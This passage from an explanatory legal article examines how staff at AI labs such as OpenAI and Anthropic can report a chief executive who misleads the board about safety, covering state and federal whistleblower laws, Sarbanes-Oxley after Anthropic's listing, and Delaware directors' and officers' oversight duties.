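### New York, Illinois and Congress

Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires published safety frameworks and incident reports, but it has no comparable channel for staff. Staff in New York have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which is broader than California's for dangers to the public. As the Institute for Law & AI explains, it covers contractors as well as employees, and a risk of significant harm to even one person is enough. It protects internal reports to a supervisor, so it is again unclear whether a call to a single director would be protected.

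Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026, requiring large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028. An auditor who compares what directors received before a release with the test records could uncover a false report without an employee complaint. The state's older Whistleblower Act may help staff more directly, because it expressly protects reports to a board member about suspected illegality or a specific danger to public health or safety. This would remove the doubt that California law leaves, but only for people whose employment Illinois law covers. The leading labs are in California and London.

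The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect staff who report AI-related violations of federal law, security weaknesses or serious dangers to the public, including reports made inside the company. AIWI noted in January 2026 that Congress had not enacted it. The Act would cover a report about a dangerous model even if the developer had broken no law, but again it would not cover a report that a chief executive had hidden an investment from directors. The Senate bill that gained support after Jacob Coxon's resignation concerns regulators' power to test and block models, so it has little to do with what a board hears.

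The White House has relied on promises instead. In late September 2026, AI companies signed an accord that President Trump called "morally binding". According to Koch and his co-authors, one of its four commitments was to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Such an evaluator might hear staff concerns about models, but it would have no particular reason to compare what the chief executive knew with what the board heard.

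### What a stock market listing adds

Anthropic's staff gained further rights in November 2026, when the company went public. Anthropic (2026) announced that its registration statement took effect on 18 November, which brought it under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the audit committee of a listed company's board to set up procedures for complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing. These must include a confidential, anonymous way for employees to raise concerns. The committee, whose members must be independent directors, is responsible for the procedures rather than management, and it can hire its own lawyers at the company's expense. Most committees let compliance staff or an outside firm run the hotline, so directors still need to arrange for complaints about the chief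 executive to come straight to them. Hotline software can do this automatically when a report names the chief executive.

As a "controlled company", Anthropic can skip some of Nasdaq's independence rules, but its audit committee must still be fully independent. Newly listed companies can phase this in. The committee needs one independent member at first, a majority within 90 days and only independent members within a year. For Anthropic, the last two deadlines are 16 February and 18 November 2027.

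A false report to directors about a safety test is not usually an accounting matter, but Sarbanes-Oxley's protection from reprisal extends beyond accounting. It covers an employee who reasonably believes that someone has committed securities fraud, certain other frauds or a breach of the securities regulator's rules, and who tells the government, a supervisor or another person in the company with authority to investigate. Suppose Anthropic told investors that it had tested a model in a particular way, and a researcher knew that the statement was false and that Dario Amodei had approved it. The researcher could report this as suspected securities fraud. The researcher would have a much weaker claim to protection if Amodei had told the same falsehood only to the directors.

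In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that employees suing under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act need not prove a retaliatory motive, only that their report contributed to the punishment. Another federal law, the Dodd-Frank Act, offers double back pay, but, as AIWI warns, the Supreme Court decided in the *Digital Realty* case that it does not protect people who report only inside the company. An executive who tells only the audit committee therefore has to rely on Sarbanes-Oxley. Courts have mostly refused to apply that act to people who work abroad, such as Google DeepMind's researchers in London. British law, however, protects reports of danger to health or safety.

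A listing also imposes a limited duty of candour on the chief executive. With each quarterly and annual report, he must certify that he has told the auditors and the audit committee about any fraud, however small, involving management or other people important to the company's financial controls. Company lawyers who work on securities matters must report evidence of a material breach of securities law or fiduciary duty to the chief legal officer, and then to the audit committee or the whole board if the response is inadequate. A lawyer who discovered that the chief executive was misquoting legal advice to directors might have to tell the directors. OpenAI has not listed its shares, so neither duty applies there yet.

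### What Delaware expects of directors and officers

OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so Delaware's courts decide what their directors and officers owe them. Directors there have a duty of oversight that dates from *Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million after a federal investigation into payments to doctors, and shareholders blamed the board for not noticing the payments. Chancellor William Allen decided that directors must try in good faith to have a system that brings them important information. But he called a claim that directors failed in this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. Later decisions confirmed that directors are liable under this duty only for bad faith, which means making no real effort to set up such a system, or having one and knowingly ignoring its warnings.

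*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) applied directors' duty of oversight to safety. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. According to the shareholders' complaint, managers had received several reports of contamination in the preceding years, but the board's minutes showed no sign that directors had heard of them. The board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was critical to a company that made only food. The case later settled for $60 million.

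An AI lab's situation clearly resembles Blue Bell's, but only in part. Blue Bell's directors failed to oversee compliance with food safety law, whereas Delaware courts have been reluctant to hold directors liable for missing ordinary business risks that involve no lawbreaking. Before 2026, few laws required AI developers to manage catastrophic risk, so directors who heard nothing about it might have escaped liability. SB 53 gives directors specific rules to oversee, which probably strengthens a future shareholder's case even though the law was not written for shareholders.

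When shareholders sued Boeing's directors over two fatal crashes of its 737 MAX, a Delaware court counted it against the directors that the board had no way to receive internal safety complaints. A lab's board would run a similar risk if it never asked where the hotline's safety reports go.

In 2023 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of Delaware extended directors' duty of oversight to officers. McDonald's shareholders had accused the company's former head of human resources of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. Laster decided that officers have to deal with serious warning signs or report them upward, usually only within their own areas. He dismissed the claims against the directors a few weeks later because they had responded to the problem.

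A chief technology officer who sees the chief executive misleading the board about safety can report upward only to the directors. Staying silent might breach the officer's duty, even though many employees feel that going over the boss's head is improper. But officers are liable only for bad faith, so one who stays silent because the evidence is thin faces little risk of liability.

The chief executive's own duty to inform the board is clearer. In *City of Fort Myers v. Haley* (2020), Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a suit against a chief executive who had negotiated a merger without telling his board about a proposal that could have greatly increased his pay. An officer can therefore be personally liable for withholding information that directors would want before a decision, especially one in which he has a personal interest. If the directors' allegations about the Startup Fund were true,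 it would have raised a similar question at an ordinary company.

Delaware law gives a director the right to inspect the company's records for a purpose related to the director's role. A single independent director can use this right without a board vote, which helps to test a complaint when the other directors are loyal to the chief executive. Management may resist, though, and if the director has to go to court, the request will not stay secret.

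Shareholder lawsuits work slowly. They usually follow the harm, and any damages normally go to the company. But even before any harm occurs, the cases give directors a personal reason to want a reporting channel and to read what comes through it.

### Whether to file a report or telephone a director

Critics of formal channels doubt that a company can police its own leaders. Koch and his co-authors argue that AI companies that regulate themselves share only what they want to. Transformer wondered how much of OpenAI's original policy was public relations, since it followed a row over exit agreements. It also pointed out that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff without giving a reason, because they are employed at will. AIWI adds that a promise in a company policy may not be enforceable in court. It also quotes the National Whistleblower Center's advice that insiders should generally avoid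 internal channels, especially when company lawyers handle the reports, because those lawyers must act for the company, not the whistleblower.

AIWI cites research which found that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most whistleblowers report to their own company first, so internal reporters would make up most of these cases even if reporting internally were no riskier than going to a regulator.

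The point about lawyers is also weaker when the complaint is about the chief executive. His interests may then conflict with the company's, and a lawyer who acts for the company ought to take the matter to the board. Lawyers who depend on him for their jobs may not do so, which is a good reason to send the report to a director at the same time.

Formal reporting channels are too slow only in some cases. OpenAI aims to update people who report concerns within 30 days, and the four directors who dismissed Altman took longer than that to decide. But a month would be much too long if a dangerous model were due for release within days. An executive who knew of such a release would do better to telephone the head of the Safety and Security Committee first and file the paperwork afterwards.

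A written report has several advantages over a call. It records the date and wording of the complaint, so nobody can later claim that its author invented it after losing an argument. It may bring legal protection. It is also harder for a director to ignore, because knowingly ignoring a written warning comes closer to the bad faith that Delaware law punishes. Murati's evidence reached the directors as screenshots inside another person's memo. If she had put her account of the legal advice in her own report, the directors would have known what she was alleging and whether she wanted anyone to act on it.

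But a report that only Compliance receives can leak to the chief executive before any director reads it. The person filing it also can't check how the directors would react, whereas Sutskever could talk to them first and stop if they were hostile. Most executives in his position would therefore probably still start with a conversation, which is sensible as long as the formal channel goes through the chief executive's staff.

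An executive could speak to an independent director and then, after consulting their own lawyer, send that director and the audit committee's chair a signed account through a channel the law protects. A board could make this easier by publishing the name of one independent director who receives every complaint about the chief executive, and a rule that nobody in management sees a complaint until that director agrees. OpenAI's published policy contains no such rule, and neither do the published parts of Anthropic's system.
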